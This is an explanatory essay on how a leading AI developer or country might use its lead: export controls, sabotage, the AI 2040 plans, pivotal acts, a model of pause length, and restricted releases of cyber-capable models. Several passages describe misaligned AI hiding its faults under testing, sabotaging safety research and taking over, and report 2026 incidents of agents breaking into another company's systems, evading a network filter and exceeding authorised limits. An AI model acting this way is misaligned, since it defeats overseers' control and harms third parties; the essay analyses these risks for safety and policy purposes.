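The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the rules have changed several times. In November 2025, the White House decided to block the B30A, a weakened version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip for the Chinese market, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*. A month later, it allowed selected Chinese customers to buy the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell, but continued to block Blackwell chips. Each H200 has to pass through the United States for inspection, and the government collects a 25% duty, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

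The November 2026 rules restrict the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that they also require export licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that the chips will be diverted to China. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) says the aim is to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models.

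Many chips had already got through. American officials believe DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Blackwell chips and has a data centre full of them in Inner Mongolia, though Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) reports that the officials were unsure how the company obtained them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said his research found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

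It is hard to tell how much the controls delay China. The average gap of seven months between American and Chinese developers doesn't measure the delay, because China might have caught up or taken the lead without the controls. The estimate for remote access gives a rough idea of how much delay the newest rules could add. If China lost a quarter of its computing power, it could do the same work once better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed by a quarter. With that need falling threefold each year, this would take about three months. Losing a third would mean a delay of between four and five months.

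Companies that depend heavily on foreign data centres would lose more time. The clearest case so far is Moonshot, which expects a delay of at least six months if it loses all overseas access, though this forecast comes from one anonymous source. Controls that left China with only a tenth of the leader's computing power could delay it by about two years.

### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

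In his January 2025 essay on export controls, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's cheap models made these controls more important. When training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on training smarter models, so whoever has more chips can still get further ahead. He also thought smuggling would be limited by its scale, because a country can hide $1 billion of trade much more easily than $10 billion or $100 billion. This argument doesn't cover the large share of computing that is rented, because renting doesn't require moving chips across China's border.

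The main objection is that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Tom's Hardware, reporting on the H200 decision, said Chinese companies had worked harder on their own chips since 2022 and Huawei's Ascend 910C had made significant progress. Nvidia lost its entire share of the Chinese market. American officials therefore allowed H200 sales partly to slow China's push for independence. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned that China "will win" the AI race because subsidised electricity makes it affordable to run less efficient Chinese chips, though Nvidia had a lot to gain from fewer restrictions.

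Selling chips might not have stopped this push either. The Decoder reports that Beijing had told companies to avoid Nvidia hardware to strengthen its own industry. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese regulators considered requiring buyers to show that they were also investing in Chinese chips. So the controls probably increased an effort that Beijing would have made anyway.

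Three years after the first controls, Chinese chips were still well behind. The Institute for Progress rated even the weakened B30A as more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip. New factories take years to build, so the growth of a Chinese chip industry matters little to a leader that only needs to keep its lead for a few months. But that growth could defeat the policy of a leader that wants to block China for twenty years, and the factories would remain even if the leader later removed the controls.

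A leader can also withhold its models and methods. DeepSeek estimates internally that ending distillation would set it back about three to six months. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American research would slow China too. If he is right, a leader's lead would shrink by less than the length of any pause it takes, at least while its rival is still copying it.

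### Sabotage

Sabotage can mean anything from corrupting a rival's software to bombing its data centres. It doesn't need the rival's consent, and parts of it might stay secret. But destroying data centres is a poor way to cause a long delay. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which means that each seven months adds as much capacity as existed before. A rival that lost every AI chip but kept receiving new ones at that pace would be back at its old capacity in seven months, and it would still have its researchers and methods.

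A leader that starts six months ahead might then have about 13 months in all. The delay would be longer if export controls limited the supply of replacement chips, or if the rival had nowhere to install them. A delay of several years would probably require damaging chip factories, which would be a much more serious attack on the rival's economy. The rival might retaliate against the leader's data centres or begin a wider war.

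An attack can also make a rival more determined. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before Iraq had a dedicated nuclear weapons programme. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to start a secret one. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991, so it is debatable whether the attack failed. But the secret programme was harder to find and bomb.

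### Plan B

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which includes a scenario for a sabotage campaign. It describes five courses an American president might choose between in around 2028. In Plan D, which stands for "default" or "do nothing", companies race as fast as they can. Plan C adds safety measures but delays American AI by only a few months, so that it stays ahead of China. Plan B includes the same slowdown, but an American-led coalition also attacks China's AI programme to keep China from overtaking it. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance. Plan S stops AI development altogether.

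In the Plan B scenario, conflict starts after negotiations fail. Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that they fail because the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance with a deal, which China finds unacceptable. The coalition then uses cyberattacks and bombing to slow China down. The president must eventually choose between war and handing power to AI systems that humans may not have had time to make trustworthy.

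The paper ranks Plan B below a deal mainly because it gains too little time. Under Plan C, a pause of more than a few months would let China win, and sabotage allows a longer pause only while the attacks keep working. In the Plan A scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both countries can then limit AI development much more strictly, since neither has to fear that the other is racing ahead. Under Plan B, the coalition also remains under pressure to give AI systems control of weapons and research, because it is fighting an enemy that may do the same.

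This ranking compares what would happen if each plan were carried out. The paper estimates only a 5% to 20% chance that Plan A, or something like it, will happen, and a president might turn to sabotage because China had refused every reasonable offer. But in the scenario, the negotiations fail because of an American refusal. A government that would rather bomb a rival than admit the rival's inspectors should be very sure that inspections would harm it more than a war. Attacking first also makes a later deal harder, since the rival would have to admit inspectors from the country that had just bombed it.

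### A ban negotiated from strength

A leader can also use its position to get a better agreement. It could offer the rival access to safe AI systems and a share of the wealth they produce, and threaten to race ahead if the rival refuses. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China might accept because its government may also fear losing control of AI, and because a country losing a race gains from an enforced tie. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, wrote small parts of Plan A and openly supports it.

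The second reason becomes weaker as China catches up. A leader with a large lead may not want to give it up, but if it waits until the lead is almost gone, it has little to offer. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. The United States would then show restraint before asking China to do the same, though China could use the time to narrow the gap.

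Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban some dangerous research until development can continue safely. Because neither country trusts the other, verification is a key part of the proposal.

A broken agreement could leave the world in more danger than before. Plan A pauses software progress at the edge of an intelligence explosion, but countries keep building chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to building a city from flammable material next to a fire. In the scenario, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the race would restart with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power, and an intelligence explosion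 could be much faster. A proposed safeguard would enable both countries to destroy the computing power added during the deal if it breaks down.

A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed destroying the chip supply chain instead, including the factories and the machines that make their equipment. He guessed that rebuilding it and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to revive the agreement. One of the authors thought this might be as good as Plan A, but objected that a secret project with 100,000 chips could give its owner a large advantage in a world that had given up advanced computing, whereas it would matter little alongside vast legal data centres. The commenter replied that chips mostly wear out after about five years, and that a secret project could not easily replace them.

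### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky argues that the leader needs to carry out a pivotal act, a single deed that ends the danger from other projects, because its own restraint protects nobody for long. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he expected that two years after the first actor became able to destroy the world with AI, five others would be able to do so, and one careless actor among them would be enough to cause the disaster. Even a developer that had solved alignment for its own system would need to stop the others.

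Yudkowsky's example of blocking rivals is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI mostly runs on. He uses it to show how powerful an AI would have to be, but he does not recommend it, and he says the real options are politically unacceptable to discuss. The AI would have to be safe enough for one limited job, which may be easier than building an AI that people can trust to run the world.

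The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that planning such an act makes the situation worse. Employees would have to trust their leaders to use an overwhelming weapon only for the agreed purpose. Other companies and governments would have good reason to fear the developer, and might try to stop it or to get the same capability first. They would also be less willing to share safety research or admit dangerous mistakes. Critch wanted many institutions to bring about the same result together. For example, a developer could demonstrate the danger to governments, which already have the authority to close data centres.

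Defenders answer that governments may not act in time, even after a clear warning. They often point to the COVID-19 pandemic, which did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. They also argue that an agreement most developers obey is not enough if a single developer who ignores it can kill everyone.

How much this last point matters depends on how dangerous each project is. Suppose that 20 projects each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 64%, and an agreement that stops 18 of them reduces it to about 10%. But if each project has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same agreement still leaves a 99% chance. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is close to the higher figure, so partial cooperation looks almost useless to him. Someone who thinks it is closer to 5% has much more reason to avoid the distrust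 that Critch describes.

Critch's objection is stronger before the leader has superintelligence than afterwards. Announcing a plan to block rivals gives them years to react while the leader can't yet carry it out. But keeping the plan secret may not help much, because rivals can work out what a sole superintelligence would let the leader do. To reassure them, the leader would have to accept limits that rivals can check, such as inspections or shared control.

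Yudkowsky has since favoured government action more. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, he called for an international ban on large training runs and said that countries should be willing to destroy illegal data centres by air strike. He co-founded the institute where Scher and colleagues developed their agreement. An international ban answers part of Critch's objection, because states would act under public rules instead of leaving the decision to one company, but it still relies on force against states that refuse.

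### How long a block must last

Destroying every AI chip would end the danger only until someone built more, which the commenter guesses could take 10 to 20 years. The leader would have to destroy the new chips too, or watch the factories so that nobody could make them. Any way of blocking rivals has to last for as long as someone else could build superintelligence, unless the leader uses the time to make the technology safe or to prepare the world for it.

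Agreements seldom last that long. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an agreement has the same chance *q* of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving *t* years is

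(1 − *q*)^*t*.

If a block on rivals has a 5% risk of failing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, a 21% chance of lasting thirty, and an 8% chance of lasting fifty. To have a 90% chance of lasting fifty years, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.2%.

Some chips would also stay hidden. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the power use of large data centres. It thinks a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

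That estimate depends on slow progress in algorithms. Suppose an intelligence explosion would have needed all of a country's chips when the agreement began. A project with 1.5% of those chips would have to wait until better algorithms cut the requirement 67-fold. This would take less than four years if the requirement fell threefold a year, and just over ten if the yearly fall slowed to 1.5-fold. Plan A therefore also tries to slow algorithmic research, which is harder to monitor than a data centre.

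As the cost of building dangerous AI falls, the leader has to watch more places. At first, monitoring a few chip factories and some enormous data centres may be enough. Astral Codex Ten warns that an agreement that doesn't rely on trust becomes impossible once a university's computers are powerful enough to build such AI, because anyone could hide a few computers. A government could try to prevent this by limiting faster hardware, but that might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth.

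Blocking rivals might also require restricting the spread of research. Another commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to punish researchers who share advances in AI, much as the United States restricted knowledge of military radar after the Second World War. A co-author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. They also would not protect Washington and Beijing from each other, because if both knew a very efficient method, either could use it in secret.

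According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, one of the most common objections to Plan A was that it would create a "global panopticon". This is exaggerated for the first years of a ban, because governments already track exports of advanced chips, only a few companies make them, and inspectors in a data centre don't need to read anyone's private messages. The objection is stronger later, if a dangerous system can run on a handful of ordinary computers. A leader could then use its own AI to search financial records, shipments and communications for signs of a secret project. People would have to trust the AI enforcers, and the same tools could be used to find political opponents.

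A time limit is the best protection against such an outcome, and the AI Futures Project wants countries to get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two. But the limit may be hard to keep. If nobody has solved alignment after twenty years, ending the ban means accepting the danger it was meant to prevent, and the agency enforcing the ban will have strong reasons to ask for more time.

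### Disarmament

A ban on AI is difficult to enforce against a country that can answer an air strike with nuclear weapons. A leader might therefore want to disarm its rivals first, by agreement or by force. If it succeeded, it could gain the longest delay, because a disarmed country can't keep inspectors out of its data centres.

Even successful disarmament needs constant enforcement. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks and military aircraft. Germany secretly developed both in the Soviet Union during the 1920s. Allied inspectors left in 1927, and Hitler began rearming openly in 1935. The Allies had the military power to stop him but did not use it.

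West Germany and Japan are more encouraging examples. Both renounced nuclear weapons after the Second World War and have never built them, although they have the industry to do so. But they gained American protection and became prosperous allies. A disarmed rival might accept a ban on superintelligence for similar reasons, if the leader protected it and shared the benefits of AI. If the leader relied on force alone, it would have to keep enough troops, inspectors or machines in the country to stop the rival from defying the ban, as Germany defied the Treaty of Versailles by rearming in 1935.

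### A narrow ban or general dominance

Blocking superintelligence does not require controlling everything a rival does. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would stop dangerous advances but allow current, safe uses of AI. Countries could still have different governments, trade with whomever they liked and keep their own armies. An international agency that enforced only this ban would be closer to the unobtrusive singleton Bostrom imagined than to a world dictatorship.

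A leader that wants general dominance might instead use its AI to win trade disputes, change foreign governments or take territory. Rivals have much more reason to resist this than to resist a ban on one technology they may also fear. A leader that wants only the ban should therefore commit to that limit early and give its rivals a way to check its compliance.

Blocking dangerous AI can be hard to separate in practice from gaining wider power over rivals. To enforce even a narrow ban on dangerous AI against China or Russia without their consent, the leader might need enough military power to disarm them, and it could use that power for any other purpose. Someone also has to decide which AI is dangerous. A rule against training superintelligence is fairly narrow, but a leader could extend it to drones, weather models or software that competes with its own companies.

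The most important test of a ban is whether the leader also has to obey it. The Soviet Union suspected that the Baruch Plan would preserve an American monopoly, and rivals would suspect the same of a ban that exempted the leader. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that Chinese leaders would worry more about an American lead of one or two years if they believed in superintelligence. If only the leader may keep improving its AI, its lead will grow throughout the ban, making every country that accepts the ban easier to dominate.

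## Using the lead to make AI systems safer

Even if a leader blocks every rival, its own AI may be badly aligned. The leader could use its lead to reduce that danger. It would stop improving its AI at a chosen level of capability, use that AI for alignment research, and build more capable systems only when evidence suggested it was safe to do so.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that an alliance of democracies should be far enough ahead of China to "cash in" parts of its lead if safety required it. The alliance might pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its computing power from capability work to alignment research. He thought a two-year lead would leave room for this, but that with a two-month lead the alliance would rush to superintelligence for fear of China. He had little hope for a treaty, because a country that secretly broke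 it could gain a decisive advantage within months.

The United States now leads China by about six months, which is closer to his bad case than to his good one. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop distillation and the evasion of export controls. But a company that slows down also loses ground to domestic rivals, and its lead over them may be only weeks.

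A workable plan needs at least a stopping point, a use for the pause, and a test for when to resume. The leader also has to get through the race that comes before any pause. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this race carries three risks: the other side might win, fear of losing might start a war, and the hurry to be first might weaken safety practices until nobody controls the result. They don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet, so an American sprint for a safe lead could provoke China into the competition that would make such a lead necessary.

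### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his colleagues described such a pause month by month in *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in 2025. The leading company, a fictional American one called OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In the slowdown ending, one of the scenario's two, OpenBrain finds that its best system is misaligned and goes back to an older model. It uses that model to build Safer-1, which reasons in text that people can read. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but the researchers can now see that it is.

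Hundreds of outside alignment researchers join the project. They train a series of versions, read each one's reasoning, note where it departs from what they intended, and change the training method. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, an aligned model whose reasoning they can read.

Because of the delay, OpenBrain loses its entire lead, and by December 2027 its Chinese rival DeepCent has an AI of similar capability. OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because the American government has given it five times as much computing power as DeepCent has, and because American cyberattacks slow DeepCent's progress, at first by about 25% and later by 40%. In February 2028, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. A leader with the same head start but no extra chips would have had no other advantage once that lead was gone.

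OpenBrain's caution doesn't make DeepCent safer either. DeepCent suspects its own system is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It wants an alignment method that is quick and hardly reduces performance, and its government convinces itself that one of the available methods will work.

The scenario also shows how weak the evidence for continuing might be. By April 2028, OpenBrain has a superintelligence and almost a million AI researchers working at 40 times human speed. The human researchers can't keep up and disagree about whether the system is aligned. The test results look good, but AI systems wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that the system is safe. Humans might therefore approve a misaligned system because the earlier mistake that made it misaligned also corrupted the evidence.

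The scenario does not present this ending as a success. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

### Plan C and the point at which to stop

How long a leader can pause depends on who supports it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that strong international cooperation could provide about ten years for safety work, and a determined American government could provide one to three years. A leading company acting alone, which is Plan C, would have only its own lead, perhaps two to nine months. The AI Futures Project took up Plan C in *AI 2040*.

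A technical roadmap for Plan C accompanies *AI 2040*. As summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, it assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months and a company whose leaders are willing to slow down for several of them. The work has four stages:

1. **Preparation.** AI is still too weak to be a major danger or to help much with safety research. This stage ends when AI makes the labour in AI research about three times as productive.
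2. **Early use.** The company keeps improving its AI, puts it to work on safety, and guards against systems that might secretly work against it.
3. **The pause.** The company stops raising general capability and spends most of its lead on making its AI trustworthy.
4. **Handoff.** AI systems take over nearly all the work, including the design of their successors and decisions about strategy.

The pause should begin when the AI is capable enough to automate both AI research and safety research, whether or not anyone can trust it to do so yet. If the company paused earlier, its AI would contribute less to each month of safety work, but if it paused later, it would have to control a more dangerous system. The company should also keep a small part of its lead for the period after the handoff, because the AI systems will need time to work carefully too.

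The roadmap allows for other stopping points. A company with an unusually long lead could pause twice, once before this point and once at it. A company that might soon be unable to contain its AI could also stop earlier. But according to the roadmap, it is probably safer overall to accept some risk of losing control at that stage, because this leaves more time to prepare the handoff. If a company's security is poor and China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models, the company could match the pace at which China would advance by itself and lose almost none of its lead.

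The roadmap predicts that human understanding will be the bottleneck in safety research by the time developers could move on to a smarter AI. That AI could do better research, but it would have to wait while people worked out whether its earlier results were correct.

For the first stage, Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* advises a responsible company to scale up its AI aggressively and put most of its safety effort into raising awareness of the risks, preparing to have AI do safety research, and building extreme security. The advice makes sense because a company that falls behind has no lead to use for safety. But a company that never intended to pause would scale up just as aggressively, and outsiders couldn't tell it from a responsible one until the pause was due.

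The roadmap expresses little confidence in Plan C. It describes itself as a very rough draft and says the plan's most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. It recommends the plan only for a company that can't get more time. In practice, it expects companies to do worse than the plan, passing the stopping point without a pause and letting AI systems take over gradually as humans become too slow to follow.

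A company might also find during the pause that alignment is too hard. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) advises a government-run project to check continuously whether it is on course to control systems smarter than humans, and to keep the option of turning away from rapid development. A Plan C company can stop too, but its rivals will then overtake it. The roadmap suggests that stopping might still be the right choice, since the company could devote everything to safety and give its results to whoever went ahead, but doubts that any chief executive would agree to it. Plan A is better suited to this situation because the pause can continue for as long as the agreement holds.

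### What AI can and cannot speed up

Plan C depends on AI doing in months what would take people years. Labour is unlikely to be the main constraint. A million AI researchers working at 40 times human speed, as in AI 2027, would do ten million researcher-years of work in three months.

Kokotajlo still doubts that a few months would be enough. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he says that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers of human ability, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess and perhaps repeat a training run with a different design. Four such stops of two months each would take longer than the current American lead.

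AI can help most where someone can check the result quickly. It can write monitoring software, look for ways to defeat that software, search for security flaws and test thousands of small changes in training. It can also create deliberately misaligned models so researchers can test whether their methods detect and correct the misalignment. If a method fails, they know within hours or days and can try another.

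In August 2026, Anthropic studied automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that do alignment research. The study involved 28 human researchers and covered ten target failures, or particular faults to work on. Ten cases are too few to give a precise success rate. If agents fixed eight of ten, for example, their true success rate on similar faults could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. More importantly, someone has to identify a fault before it can become a target, so success in such a study is weak evidence that AI agents would find faults nobody had noticed.

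Kokotajlo worries most about such hidden failures. A misaligned AI that knows it is being tested may behave well until it no longer needs to. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem, so the developer won't learn that its methods aren't working. If the AIs doing the research are misaligned, they might also do poor safety work on purpose or build hidden faults into the next system.

Some tests take a long time no matter how many researchers work on them. AI systems that keep learning while in use may change in ways that a short test can't show. To find out how such a system behaves after six months among real users, a developer has to wait six months or trust a simulation. A developer with a six-month lead could complete one such trial but would have no time to correct a fault and run the trial again.

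Human understanding is also slow. Suppose a person can check 1,000 researcher-days of work in one day. The million AI researchers in AI 2027 produce 40 million researcher-days of work every day, so checking all of it would take 40,000 qualified people. People could check only a sample or let other AI systems do the checking. But a sample may miss a rare but disastrous fault, and using other AI systems works only if they are trustworthy.

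Public consent may take even longer. A six-month pause could begin and end between two American national elections, so voters might have no say in whether to build superintelligence or what values to give it. AI advisers could help people understand the choice, but Kokotajlo points out that people would still think at ordinary human speed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he also wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their safety work. This openness would do the leader little harm under an agreement like Plan A, but under Plan C the rival could use the published methods to catch up and shorten the pause.

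### How long should the pause be?

A simple model shows how the leader might choose between more safety work and a larger lead. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose the leader could deploy superintelligence today with a 40% risk of catastrophe, and every six months of safety work halves this risk. A rival will be ready at some time in the next 12 months, with every moment equally likely. If the rival deploys first, the risk is 40%. If the leader works on safety for *t* months before deploying, the rival gets there first with probability *t*/12, and the total risk is

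(*t*/12) × 40% + (1 − *t*/12) × 40% × 2^(−*t*/6).

| Months of safety work | Chance that the rival is first | Risk from the leader's system | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 25% | 28% | 31% |
| 5 | 42% | 22% | 30% |
| 9 | 75% | 14% | 34% |
| 12 | 100% | 10% | 40% |

The best delay is about five months, which reduces the total risk from 40% to about 30%. After that, each extra month adds more risk from the rival than it removes from the leader's system. At twelve months, the rival is certain to have deployed first, so the leader's safety work has achieved nothing.

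Now suppose the leader can block the rival in some way that adds 12 months to its arrival. The leader can then do twelve months of safety work without any chance of being overtaken, and the risk falls to 10%. But blocking could itself cause a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. If the chance of this is *b*, blocking is better than the five-month delay only when

*b* + (1 − *b*) × 10% < 30%,

which means that *b* must be below about 22%. A leader that thinks sabotage has a 30% chance of leading to nuclear war should therefore accept the shorter pause.

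The least certain assumption is how quickly safety work reduces the risk. The next table changes only that.

| Time for the risk to halve | Best delay without blocking | Total risk without blocking | Risk after 12 months behind a block | Highest acceptable risk from blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.4 months | 24% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 6 months | 5.1 months | 30% | 10% | 22% |
| 12 months | 5.5 months | 34% | 20% | 18% |
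| 24 months | 5.7 months | 37% | 28% | 12% |

The best delay hardly changes, because it depends mostly on when the rival might arrive, but the benefit changes a lot. If Kokotajlo is right that alignment will take years, the last row is closer to the truth, and the leader's whole pause reduces the risk by only three percentage points. Blocking the rival then also gains less, so it justifies accepting less danger. A leader in that position needs years of extra time, which an agreement could provide more safely than a one-year block.

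The leader could also reduce the risk by learning the rival's schedule or sharing its safety methods. If it knew exactly when the rival would be ready, it could keep working on safety until just before that day. With the original numbers, the average risk would fall from 30% to about 22%. Such knowledge is hard to get, though, and American analysts misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by four years. If sharing safety methods halved the rival's risk to 20%, the leader could safely wait longer. The best delay would then be nearly nine months, with a total risk of about 19%. But the rival has to be willing to use the methods, and DeepCent was unwilling when they reduced performance too much.

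In the model, the real danger falls steadily with every month of work, but safety research may make no progress for a year and then suddenly solve a problem. The model also leaves out hidden failures. The faults that developers can see may disappear while the hidden ones remain, and the leader would then think that its risk had fallen to 20% when it was still close to 40%.

### Do leaders slow down?

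A plan to use the lead for safety helps only if the leader follows it. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

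This condition makes sense because if a company without a lead stops, a less careful one may take its place. But the condition may rarely be met. Several careful companies only weeks apart could each conclude that their lead was too small, and none would pause. Each company also judges the size of its own lead, and has a commercial reason to find it too small.

OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after accidents. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August, OpenAI announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

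A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

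These pauses suggest that some slowdown is possible despite competition. OpenAI had no clear lead when it paused. In early September, its public model was level with Anthropic's best on the Artificial Analysis index, and Anthropic released a stronger model on 22 September. Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

But they were much smaller than what Plan C requires. In the illustrative model, two weeks of safety work would reduce the total risk only from 40% to 38%. OpenAI was also responding to visible accidents, mostly by containing its agents better. An AI that hid its misalignment would cause no such accident until it was too late, so a leader that pauses only after accidents would not pause in time for the danger that worries Kokotajlo most.

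On 12 September, Amodei called for a more deliberate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing for gaining an extra year or two. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

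Evaluators could tell a company when to stop, but only the second and third steps could give it more time, because they would slow its rivals as well. In the model, if everyone waited an extra year, the risk would fall to 10%, as it would with a successful block, but without the danger of an attack. With two extra years, it would fall to 2.5% if safety work kept halving the risk every six months.

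## Using the lead to strengthen the world's defences

Even if the leader's own AI is safe, rivals will eventually reach the same capability, and criminals or an AI that has escaped human control may too. The leader can use its lead to prepare the world for this by repairing software, slowing the spread of new diseases, protecting physical sites and learning to detect dangerous AI activity.

Suppose the leader's AI can find a weakness *L* months before an attacker's AI can. The world then needs *D* months to find the weakness, design a remedy and install it. If *D* is smaller than *L*, the attacker comes too late. If it is larger, people remain exposed for

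*D* − *L* months.

AI can greatly speed up finding weaknesses and designing remedies, but installing those remedies often depends on millions of people. Even a remedy that everyone has installed may fail against a more capable attacker.

### The restricted releases of 2026

Two AI companies tried this on a small scale in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public but gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

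The partners were to use the model for defence, such as scanning their own code, and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The first agreements were confidential, but a month later Anthropic let partners publish the flaws they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

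In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet security requirements, and that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 had this one, or at most 0.2% of that number. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

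Governments can also decide who gets defended. The US government suspended all access to the next version, Mythos 5, under export-control rules, and Anthropic later restored access for some American organisations. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The public gets Fable, a version of the same model with safeguards that block dangerous requests.

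OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. On 1 September, it rated Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At first, only a small group of testers got its full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name them. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate defensive work. It mentions two unknown flaws that Astra used in one test but gives no total of flaws found or repaired, so only Anthropic's programme can be measured.

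### Thousands of flaws, hundreds of repairs

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, and Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. The table tracks the flaws found in those projects. The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard that Anthropic maintains (Anthropic, 2026).

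| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

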